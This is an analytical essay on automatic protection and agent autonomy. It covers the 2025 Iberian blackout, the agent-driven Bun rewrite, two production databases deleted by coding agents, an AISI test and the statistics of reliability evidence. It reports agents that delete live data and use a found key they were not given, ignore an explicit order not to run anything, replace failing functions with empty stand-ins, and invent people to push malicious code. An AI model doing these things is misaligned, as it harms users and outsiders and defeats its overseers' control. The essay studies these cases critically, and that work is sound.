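On 28 April 2025 the voltage on Spain's grid rose, and power plants disconnected to protect their equipment. The rise was real, unlike the false sensor reading that led MCAS to push the nose down on Lion Air 610. The disconnections drove the voltage higher, which made more plants disconnect. In less than 90 seconds continental Spain and Portugal lost all power, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity, some for as long as 16 hours.

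### Why a power plant disconnects

Excessive voltage can break down the insulation in transformers and cables, and destroy the electronics that connect solar panels to the grid. A power plant therefore has a relay that disconnects it from the grid if the voltage stays above a set limit for a set time. The delay lets brief, harmless spikes pass. Disconnecting protects the plant's equipment, and a needless disconnection costs the owner only some lost sales.

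One disconnection shouldn't disrupt the grid either, because operators follow the "N-1" rule, which requires the system to survive the loss of any one component, such as a power plant or a line.

Besides the power that runs appliances, however, an alternating-current grid carries *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Many Spanish plants were absorbing it, so their disconnection raised the voltage.

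Most wind and solar plants also absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, as Spanish rules required. For example, a plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts (MW) would absorb only 10 units if its output fell to 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high.

### The morning of 28 April

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026.

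Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) network to run at up to 435 kV, above the common European limit of 420 kV. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report, describes the safety margin between these limits as very small or non-existent.

The voltage became more variable from about 9:00, and shortly after 10:30 it came close to 435 kV in part of the network. From 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22, power and voltage swung back and forth. Operators damped the swings by cutting exports to France and switching on more lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raises voltage.

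Operators could lower the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but they had to connect them by hand. They had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the swings briefly made the voltage too low. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's presentation to the press, about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use at 12:32. At that time, the voltage was below 420 kV and the swings had stopped.

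### Eighty-four seconds

During the next minute large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW, so they also absorbed less reactive power. The disconnections began in the same minute. The table combines Power Magazine's figures with the timings in Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which summarises the factual report:

| Time | Event | Power lost |
|---|---|---|
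| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| Same period | Local networks draw more from the main grid, perhaps because rooftop solar panels disconnect | 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects several plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW |
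| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Cascade continues |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco disconnects | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses | |

The losses up to 12:33:18 add up to 2,535 MW, although part of the 317 MW may have been an ordinary rise in demand. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the blackout eventually left 25,638 MW of demand unserved in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. The early losses were equal to about 8 percent of that total.

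Spain and Portugal both had an automatic defence that disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls. Low frequency usually means that demand exceeds supply, so cutting demand helps. The defence worked as designed, but this time the frequency was falling because high voltage was causing power plants to disconnect. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. According to *Spain's Historic Blackout Blamed On Poor Voltage Control* (2025), an article on the Spanish government's inquiry, cutting demand may have made the overvoltage worse.

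As the grid failed, Spain's nuclear reactors shut down automatically too. That was the right response for each reactor, but it removed plants that could have helped restart the grid.

### Disconnections that came too early

A relay can follow its setting exactly and still disconnect a plant too early if the owner chose the wrong setting. The panel found plants with voltage limits lower than the rules required, and relays that acted instantly instead of waiting for a spike to pass. Some relays also measured the voltage away from the plant's connection to the grid.

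Whether the disconnection at Granada appears justified depends on where the voltage is measured. The relay there responded to high voltage on the plants' side of the transformer. On the grid's side, the voltage was 417.9 kV, within even the stricter European limit. The relay may have protected local equipment from a real overvoltage, but the voltage on the main grid did not justify disconnecting.

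The Badajoz disconnections are harder to classify. One instrument recorded 435.4 kV at the time of the first, but the loss of the plants may already have affected that reading. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the factual report, gives last readings of between 429.9 and 434.0 kV from another monitoring system. Plants had to stay connected up to at least 435 kV, so a few kilovolts determine whether an overvoltage trip there would have been premature. When the panel published its factual report, it didn't know why either substation had disconnected.

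Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the rules, while the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2026), counts at least nine. The panel struggled to get good data from several Spanish power companies, and according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, it couldn't establish the cause of most of the disconnections in the five provinces. Once the voltage had passed 435 kV, many plants no longer had to stay connected, so much of the later cascade was probably within the rules.

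### Cause or consequence

The panel names no single root cause and treats the disconnections as both a cause and a consequence of rising voltage. In its diagram of causes, poor voltage control lets the voltage rise quickly and plants disconnect. Those plants then stop absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises again.

Voltage control still looks like the more basic problem. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Correct relay settings alone may not have been enough, because the rules let many plants disconnect at voltages barely above the maximum Spain allowed for running the grid.

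*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre, rejects the views of commentators who blamed renewable energy or a shortage of the heavy spinning generators that slow changes in frequency. The panel's simulations support the paper on the shortage, since extra spinning mass would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe. The way Spain ran its wind and solar plants did contribute, but those plants were following the rules when they absorbed reactive power in proportion to output.

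### The dispute over responsibility

IET's *Poor planning by grid operator REE blamed for April blackout* reports that in June 2025 the Spanish government put most of the blame on Red Eléctrica for failing to manage the voltage. As part of its argument, the government pointed to a power plant in Andalusia that became unavailable the evening before the blackout. Another plant replaced it overnight, but in the morning Red Eléctrica decided that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. In its *Análisis de las circunstancias que concurrieron en el cero eléctrico*, the government's Comité de Análisis also found fault with plants, describing some disconnections as apparently improper.

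Red Eléctrica blames the generating companies. It says that plants disconnected incorrectly and that several conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. It points out that the panel didn't list Red Eléctrica's scheduling of plants among the causes. It also cites simulations, run by panel members from outside the company, in which the grid survived because those conventional plants absorbed more reactive power.

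The panel found that conventional plants had fallen short, but Spanish rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and a plant that missed its target faced no penalty. The simulations show that absorbing more reactive power would have prevented the blackout, but not who should have absorbed it. Red Eléctrica's own unconnected reactors could have absorbed some.

When the final report came out, Red Eléctrica said that it "did not fail" ("no falló"). That claim is too strong, because the panel says it does not assign liability, and its list of causes includes the reactors that operators had to connect by hand.

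### What the panel wants changed

According to Power Magazine, the panel recommends that plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible, and that Spain keep its 400 kV network between 380 and 420 kV. It also recommends that grid operators check plants' protection settings, and that new rules keep small solar installations connected through short periods of high voltage. It says emergency plans should respond to fast changes in voltage as well as to low frequency. All the recommendations are voluntary.

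The panel also asks operators to investigate every unexpected disconnection, even on an ordinary day. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, notes that overvoltage had often disconnected plants and customers in Spain before the blackout. The grid had kept running each time, so these warnings were as easy to overlook as the sticking breakers before the Salem incident.

Operators should also no longer have to connect shunt reactors by hand. They had only 78 seconds between the start of the incident and the loss of the first 2,535 MW, so premise 2, that people are too slow, was true of them. Spain had automated the actions that protected individual plants but none of the actions that would have protected the grid they shared, so the blackout is a poor argument against fast automation in general.

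### Safe for one plant, unsafe for many

A simplified model with invented numbers shows how protection that works well for one plant can bring down a grid. Suppose 100 plants have voltage limits spread evenly over 20 kV, so each extra kilovolt disconnects five of them. If each disconnection raises the voltage by 0.1 kV, it causes half a further disconnection on average. That half causes a quarter, and so on. Counting the first, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 disconnections, so the cascade soon ends.

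If all 100 limits instead lie within 5 kV of each other, each extra kilovolt disconnects 20 plants, each disconnection causes two more, and the cascade continues until every plant has disconnected. In general, if each extra kilovolt disconnects *n* plants and each disconnection raises the voltage by *r* kilovolts, the cascade tends to die out when *n* × *r* is below 1 and to grow when it is above 1. Each relay works just as well when the limits are close together, so testing the relays one at a time would not reveal the danger.

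Spreading out the limits only partly solves the problem, because some plants in Spain had limits so low that they disconnected too early. It also helps to reduce *r* by having other equipment absorb the reactive power that a plant stops absorbing when it disconnects. Running the grid well below the limits makes a first disconnection less likely.

North Macedonia had a simpler version of the same failure three weeks later. ENTSO-E (2026) found that the country's grid had been running above the 420 kV limit when overvoltage protection disconnected every transformer between the 400 kV and 110 kV networks. This caused a blackout, whereas disconnecting only one transformer to protect it would have been an ordinary event.

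These cases show that *C*, the cost of a needless action in the rough test for acting immediately, depends on how many plants disconnect together. If only one plant disconnects, *C* is a little lost revenue, but if many do, it includes the cost of a blackout. The earlier cost estimate for a needless reactor trip assumed that other plants could make up the missing power.

The blackout also shows that disconnection is a safe state for the public only while the rest of the grid can carry the load. A solar plant can stay disconnected for a week without harm if other plants supply its customers. When every plant stopped, stopping was still safe for each plant's equipment, but trains, traffic signals and telephone networks failed, as did several attempts to restart regional grids.

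### Many copies of one agent

The panel studied a power grid, so applying its findings to AI agents is an inference. The resemblance is closest when one organisation runs many copies of the same agent and they all respond to the same signal.

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses 2,000 copies of an agent to order medicines, one for each shop. A guard halts any copy that receives an unfamiliar reply from a supplier's website. If one copy halts, a pharmacist can order by phone. But if the supplier redesigns its website overnight, all 2,000 copies halt the next morning, and the phone lines can't handle the calls. This happens even though every guard followed its rule, and testing a single copy would not have revealed the problem.

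Copies can also do harm by acting together. If each copy responds to a notice of a possible shortage by ordering an extra two weeks' supply of a medicine, each order may be prudent, but 2,000 of them could create the shortage. The supplier would then send more notices, and the copies would order still more. Human buyers might panic too, but 2,000 of them would probably not all make the same decision within a minute.

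The comparison has limits, because an operator can often restart halted software in minutes and much of what agents do can wait until then. A developer may also want every copy to halt at once, for example if they all have the same dangerous fault. Still, whoever installs a guard on thousands of copies needs to know what happens when they all halt together. For the pharmacy, that means keeping enough staff who can still order the urgent medicines themselves.

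## General-purpose agents at work without supervision, 2025 and 2026

The pharmacy's 2,000 ordering agents are hypothetical, but people already let real agents run for long stretches without approving each step, mostly to write software. Some of that work has gone very well, but in other cases an agent has deleted an organisation's live data.

### How an agent chooses its next step

An agent works in a loop. A language model reads the user's goal and a record of what has happened so far, plans the next step, and calls a *tool*, a function that does something outside the conversation, such as opening a file, running a program or sending an email. The software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats.

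Suppose the agent arranging a conference writes to three hotels and all are full. It can look for a fourth, suggest another date or ask about a university hall, even though nobody wrote a rule for full hotels. This flexibility is the main reason to use an agent, but it also means the loop lacks three things that every protective device so far has had.

A general-purpose agent has no fixed trigger like the set point at which a reactor trips. A user's request starts the agent, but each later action depends on how the model interprets the record so far. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, contrast this with traditional safety-critical software, in which engineers write down the permitted sequences of steps and can check them. An agent's sequence of steps emerges as the model generates text.

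A general-purpose agent has no fixed list of actions, even when it has few tools. Yu and colleagues gave their test agents only three tools, which read a file, wrote a file and ran a Python program. The third tool covers anything a Python program can do in that environment, and no one could test all of those programs in advance, the way Hook and colleagues tested the three escape manoeuvres of a light aircraft.

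An agent's stopping point isn't fixed either. An airbag fires once, but an agent normally continues until the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call. In one test by Yu and colleagues, an agent had to calculate an average profit from a file. It found the right answer within a few turns, then repeated the same calculation until it reached the limit of ten turns. The study used only four tasks and older models such as GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence of how often current agents do this. Developers can limit turns or time, as in this test, but a limit stops the agent whether or not the job is done.

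An agent can also lose its instructions during a long task. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of the task grows too long, the software often replaces the older part with a summary. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) warn that the summary may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". They cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions that their users had ruled out.

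### Eleven days on Bun

The best evidence for letting agents work unsupervised comes from a large software project. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and it has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes. Another language, Rust, detects many such mistakes before a program can run, but Sumner thought that translating Bun into Rust by hand would take three engineers about a year.

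*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code into Rust in 11 days that May. Sumner estimates that this cost about $165,000 at the model's public prices. He has an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and bought Bun in 2025, and he used a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Typically one copy wrote a change, two others checked it for faults without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. In the busiest hour the agents recorded 695 sets of changes, about one every five seconds. The translation itself took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter *The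 Pulse*, but none of the new code worked at that point. The agents spent most of the remaining time fixing errors until Bun passed its full test suite on six platforms.

The new version is known to have broken 19 things that worked before, and Sumner says his team has fixed them all. The new version also fixes 128 older bugs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the translated Bun since June. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, checked this by searching his own copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files.

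No one could have approved each of those changes as it came, so the port shows that agents can do long and valuable work without step-by-step approval. But Sumner did supervise the agents, and spent most of the 11 days reading their output and changing their instructions. Two minutes into the main translation, copies of Claude began running commands that put aside or discarded each other's work, and he had to forbid those commands. Later, when the goal was to make the code compile, the agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which satisfied the instruction but defeated its purpose. Sumner had the reviewing agents reject such workarounds.

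Two features of the job also limited the harm from mistakes. Bun already had a test suite that made more than a million checks on each platform, and the agents could run it unchanged on the new code because it was written in a different language from both the old code and the new. Nothing the agents wrote could reach Bun's users until Sumner accepted it, whereas a conference agent's email to a hotel takes effect when the agent sends it.

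### How much autonomy users allow

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers much more ordinary use than Bun, which is one project run by an expert. By default, Claude Code asks before each action, but users can turn this off. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and people who have used it 750 times do so in more than 40 percent. The median stretch of work lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and over 45 minutes by January 2026.

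Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the calls, and only 0.8 percent appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer. Most irreversible actions are harmless, because the user usually wanted them done.

The 0.8 percent is a share of actions, though, and one task can include hundreds of actions. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task with 100 tool calls would have a 55 percent chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain jobs, such as customer service, so the share of tasks that include one is lower, but it could still be far above 0.8 percent.

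The figures have other limits, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. Claude itself classified each call, using only what was visible in that call. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their work. The data end in early 2026, so they don't cover the models that Sumner and others used later that year.

### Two deleted databases

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code to set up a website with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers and databases to match a written description. Fortune (2026) attributes what happened next to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which gave the automation wrong information about what was real and what was safe to delete.

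The agent was supposed to clean up duplicates. Tom's Hardware reports that once the agent had the file in which Terraform records what it has built, it ran Terraform's "destroy" command to clear the way for a fresh start. But the file also covered the live course platform, so the command removed the platform and its database, with two and a half years of homework, projects and scores, as well as the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon, which hosted the database, helped him restore it in about 24 hours. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev mostly blames himself for relying too much on the agent. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with him, describes a chain of small decisions that each sounded reasonable.

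The second deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. An agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing. It found that a login credential didn't match and set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, though no one had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a key that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the volume that held the live database.

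Crane, the founder, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted a little over a day later. Railway kept its ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so they seemed to be lost too, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

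Railway later recovered everything, Abdelwahab writes in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Crane, who had created the key to manage web addresses, says Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do. Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed, but concedes that Railway's process for creating a key made the broadest one the easiest to get.

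When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy, and that it had broken its rules. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model can produce a plausible explanation from the record even if something else led to the action. The main rule the agent quoted was also narrower than Crane implies. It prohibited destructive commands in Git, the system programmers use to keep versions of their code, and did not mention databases.

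Clear instructions have also failed to stop agents. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor agent deleted files and shut down running programs after its user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in the feature meant to restrict the agent.

Engineers also delete databases by mistake, and nobody in these accounts compares how often people and agents do it. The two cases became news because they were dramatic, so they are not evidence of how often this happens. They do show that whether a deletion is reversible can depend on the service that receives the command. Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but no time to undo one made by a program that sent the command directly. It now allows 48 hours for both.

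Neither case involved a hazard that required the agent to act quickly. A mismatched credential in a test environment could have waited until Monday. The nine seconds mattered only because they left no time for anyone to stop the agent. Premise 2, that people are too slow, was therefore true of PocketOS only with regard to the agent's own action.

### The AISI test of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, documented a more troubling kind of behaviour in its *Incident Report* (2026). Staff ran a hacking exercise for agents on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

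In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no harm from the attempt, but according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, it considers the case its clearest example of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

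AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents internet access to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents did not break out of the test environment. In some runs, a badly configured task led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were sound. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents treated the people they contacted as part of the exercise.

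The 10 runs in 122 are therefore not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. They also hide large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

Even the figure of 9 in 43 for Mythos 5 is hard to interpret, because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. As with the breakers at Salem, counting the failures as separate events would be misleading.

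The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of the 28th. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. In this case people could act fast enough once they knew, but nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI sees the episode as part of a pattern that includes incidents OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026, in which agents under test entered outside organisations' systems without permission.

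### Imposed speed and chosen speed

A task has *imposed speed* when a hazard sets the deadline, and *chosen speed* when somebody wants the work finished sooner. An airbag has a few hundredths of a second because of the crash, and the Spanish grid operators had 78 seconds because of the rising voltage. Sumner's agents made a change every five seconds because he chose to run 64 of them at once when he could have run four.

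Some agents do face events that force them to act quickly. If an intruder is copying files from a hospital's network, the hospital loses more records with each minute of delay, and an agent that cuts the connection at once may prevent much of the harm. The uses in Anthropic's data include responding to fire emergencies and alerting staff to urgent messages, though some of the riskier uses may have been simulations. Usually only a small part of such a task is urgent. A fire alarm has to sound immediately, which an ordinary smoke detector can handle, but an order for replacement furniture can wait until a manager approves it.

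A project can also be urgent as a whole even if every step leaves time for a question. Suppose the conference deposit is due at 5 p.m. An agent that finds the right hotel at noon has five hours to ask the organiser. If it starts looking at 4:55, it may not have time to ask, but that is because it started late, and someone can start the next search earlier.

Bun is a harder case. Its memory errors were already causing crashes for users, and Sumner points out that a year-long rewrite by hand would have halted other bug and security fixes. Delay would have done real harm, but that harm would have built up over weeks and months. This left time for a person to approve the plan, the trial on three files and the final result, but not to approve thousands of changes one by one.

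Under the simplified test for acting at once, speed does not count if it is chosen rather than necessary, and most current uses of agents seem to involve only chosen speed. The case for letting agents run without supervision therefore has to rest on other grounds.

### More work than people can check

The strongest case for autonomy is that agents produce more work than people can review. The Bun port added just over a million lines. At an assumed, fairly brisk rate of 500 lines an hour, one engineer would need 2,000 hours, or about a working year, to read them all. If Sumner had needed to approve every line, he would not have got a safer port in 11 days. He says the realistic alternative was to keep the old code and fix its bugs one at a time.

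Anthropic's data suggest that users of other agents face the same problem. People were involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic's first explanation is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

People also seem to review requests less carefully as the requests become more frequent. Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93 percent of permission requests and over time stop paying close attention to them. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show that attention falls, since most requests may deserve approval, and Anthropic published the figure to introduce a feature that replaces many of the requests. But the claim is plausible. Fighter pilots turned off ground-proximity warnings that kept sounding unnecessarily, and a programmer who has approved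 200 harmless commands will probably read the next one less carefully. If managers rely on an approval step that nobody takes seriously, it can be worse than having none.

Waiting for approval also slows the work. If an agent needs ten approvals during an hour's work and each takes half an hour to arrive, the job takes six hours. Overnight, a single unanswered question can halt the work until morning.

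These points combine into a rough calculation. Let *q* be the chance that an action is a harmful mistake, *v* the chance that a reviewer catches it, and *L* the loss if nobody does. Reviewing the action saves q × v × L on average, and it is worthwhile if that exceeds the cost of the review. Suppose *q* is 1 in 10,000, *v* is one half, and a review takes 20 seconds of an engineer's time at $90 an hour, which comes to 50 cents. With invented losses, the results are these:

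| Action | Loss if it is a mistake | Average saving from review | Worth 50 cents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file that has a saved earlier version | $10 | $0.0005 | No |
| Sending a routine email to a customer | $2,000 | $0.10 | No |
| Deleting a live database | $1,000,000 | $50 | Yes |

On these figures, requiring a person to approve everything wastes nearly all of the reviewer's effort. It may also weaken the one review that matters. If hundreds of pointless requests reduce *v* from one half to one twentieth, the saving on the database falls from $50 to $5. So a defender of autonomy can argue that fewer approvals would make people safer, provided the remaining ones cover the dangerous actions. This argument is much better than the comparison with airbags, and it is convincing for work like Bun's.

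However, it depends on someone knowing in advance which row of the table an action belongs in. The PocketOS agent was about to delete a live database, but by its own account it thought the volume was part of a test copy, which would have put the action near the top of the table. Grigorev's agent was cleaning up duplicates. Both agents misjudged *L*, so a system that required approval only when the agent expected a large loss might not have required it in either case.

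Anthropic suggests that experienced users compensate for not approving each action by watching the agent. New users interrupt Claude Code in about 5 percent of its stretches of work and experienced users in about 9 percent, which suggests that experienced users are paying attention. But users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction, or to stop an agent that was slow or doing too much, so these rates don't measure how much harm people prevent. Watching also works only if the person can react before the harmful action finishes, and a deletion that takes nine seconds is probably too fast for that.

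Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. In 11 percent of those stops, it was seeking approval before acting. Stopping to ask could considerably reduce the need for people to watch it if the questions came at the right moments, but Anthropic says they may not.

The calculation also goes wrong if *L* includes only the user's own losses. When the PocketOS agent deleted the database, some of the losses fell on rental companies that had never heard of the agent, and on customers waiting at a counter for a car that Saturday morning. A user saves 50 cents for each approval she skips, so she has a reason to turn off more approvals than she would if she also had to cover other people's losses.

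## What proof of reliability is required, and whether an agent could supply it

The calculation about reviewing an agent's work assumed that one action in 10,000 is a harmful mistake. That figure was invented, yet the case for dropping most approvals depends on it. Engineers who build protective devices must support such figures with evidence, and they have worked out how much evidence each figure needs.

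### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts protective functions into four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs. For a function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, each level covers a band of average probabilities of failure on demand. The table shows these bands as the software company itemis lists them. It also shows figures from *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) for how many demands in a row a function must meet before engineers can be confident that its probability of failure is below the top of the band.

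| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands without failure, for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

Accepted devices fall in widely different bands. On the numbers alone, the Calvert Cliffs trip system, at about 3 in 100,000, falls in SIL 4, and the automatic trip in the Salem model, at 2.8 in 10,000, falls in SIL 3. The Air Force laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of ground collisions, so it would miss one in 50, which is SIL 1. That is good enough for Auto GCAS because a pilot it fails to save is no worse off than he would have been without it.

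These figures cover only failures to act. With an agent, the main worry is that it will do the wrong thing, such as deleting the wrong database. An agent that works all day is closer to the standard's category of continuous operation, where the limits are set in dangerous failures per hour. SIL 1 then requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of running day and night. If an agent takes 50 actions an hour and one in 10,000 is a harmful mistake, it makes one every 200 hours, which is 500 times the SIL 1 limit. The comparison is harsh, because most of those mistakes would do little damage and the standard is about physical danger. But it shows that the same error rate per action produces far more failures in a system that acts constantly than in one that acts once a year.

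Engineers disagree about whether the figures apply to software. According to itemis, they cover random hardware failures, and nobody can assign a meaningful probability to a fault in a program. The standard relies mainly on recommended development methods to keep such faults out. Ladkin and Littlewood accept that a program fails the same way whenever it gets the same input. But they argue that failures still have a frequency because inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, and that a protective function can't reach its required level if its software fails too often. They think developers should routinely use statistics to show that their software fails rarely enough, and know of very few who have done so adequately.

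The disagreement affects what proof an agent's developer could offer. Development methods for safety software produce written requirements and code that people can review line by line. Training a language model produces billions of numbers that nobody can review this way, so an agent would have little chance of qualifying if good development were the only acceptable evidence. Statistical evidence suits agents better, since anyone can run one many times and count its mistakes.

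### What current rules ask for

According to *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), the European Union's AI Act counts AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. High-risk systems need documentation, a check that they comply with the rules, monitoring once in use, and incident reports. The Act does not forbid full automation, but competent people must be able to oversee the system, and where relevant it must have built-in limits that it cannot override. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

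An agent that books hotels isn't a safety component, so these duties would not apply to it. Sharma and Pursiainen observe that even for a power grid, laws of this kind set broad limits and seldom give details. Technical standards are more specific. TR 5469, a 2024 report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers the safety of the whole system, including the use of ordinary safety functions around equipment that AI controls. A companion document, TS 8200, covers whether people can observe an AI system and take control of it in time.

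Sharma and Pursiainen would allow full automation for jobs such as balancing a grid within milliseconds, "where humans are physically too slow to act". They accept premise 2, but only if the design and its safeguards assure safety.

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, is more specific about conventional software. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), its guide for inspectors, treats a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 as the lowest that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system. Any claim of a probability below about 3 in 10 needs a detailed case with two parts. The company must show that the makers followed good practice at every stage, and people independent of the supplier must then examine the finished product, preferably by different methods. If they find many faults, the company must correct them and also investigate how its production process let them through.

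The closest thing to an agreed principle for agents is in the consensus report that followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff of AI developers and government safety institutes. The report says that nobody can approve every action in a long chain, and that developers should instead relax approvals when an agent's record supports doing so. Managers treat new employees similarly, but a good first month shows only that an employee doesn't make serious mistakes every week. Someone has to decide how long a record an agent needs.

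### Three thousand clean demands

Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of making a harmful mistake each time it does a certain job, independently of the other times. The chance that it does *n* jobs without a harmful mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *n* is 3,000, this is about 5 percent. So if an agent does 3,000 jobs without a harmful mistake, its developer can be 95 percent confident that *p* is below 1 in 1,000. In general, after *n* jobs without a harmful mistake, the 95 percent upper limit on *p* is about 3/n.

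One mistake makes the test longer. The developer now needs the largest *p* for which a result this good, with no more than one mistake, would still happen 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

If an agent makes one mistake in n jobs, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 4.7/n, so it takes about 4,700 jobs to support a claim that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. With two mistakes it takes about 6,300. If a developer fixes the cause of a mistake on job 2,000, the 1,999 earlier clean results don't count toward the new total, because they came from a different version of the agent.

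Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries in its final test programme without a failure. That suggests a failure rate below about 1.8 in 1,000, provided the test dives were typical of real ones. The laboratory's claim of 98 percent is much more cautious, perhaps because pilots get into situations the test flights didn't cover.

### The conditions behind the arithmetic

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote partly to discourage developers from claiming a safety level by putting a few million hours of trouble-free operation into a formula. The formula holds only under strict conditions, and most of them would be hard for a general-purpose agent to meet.

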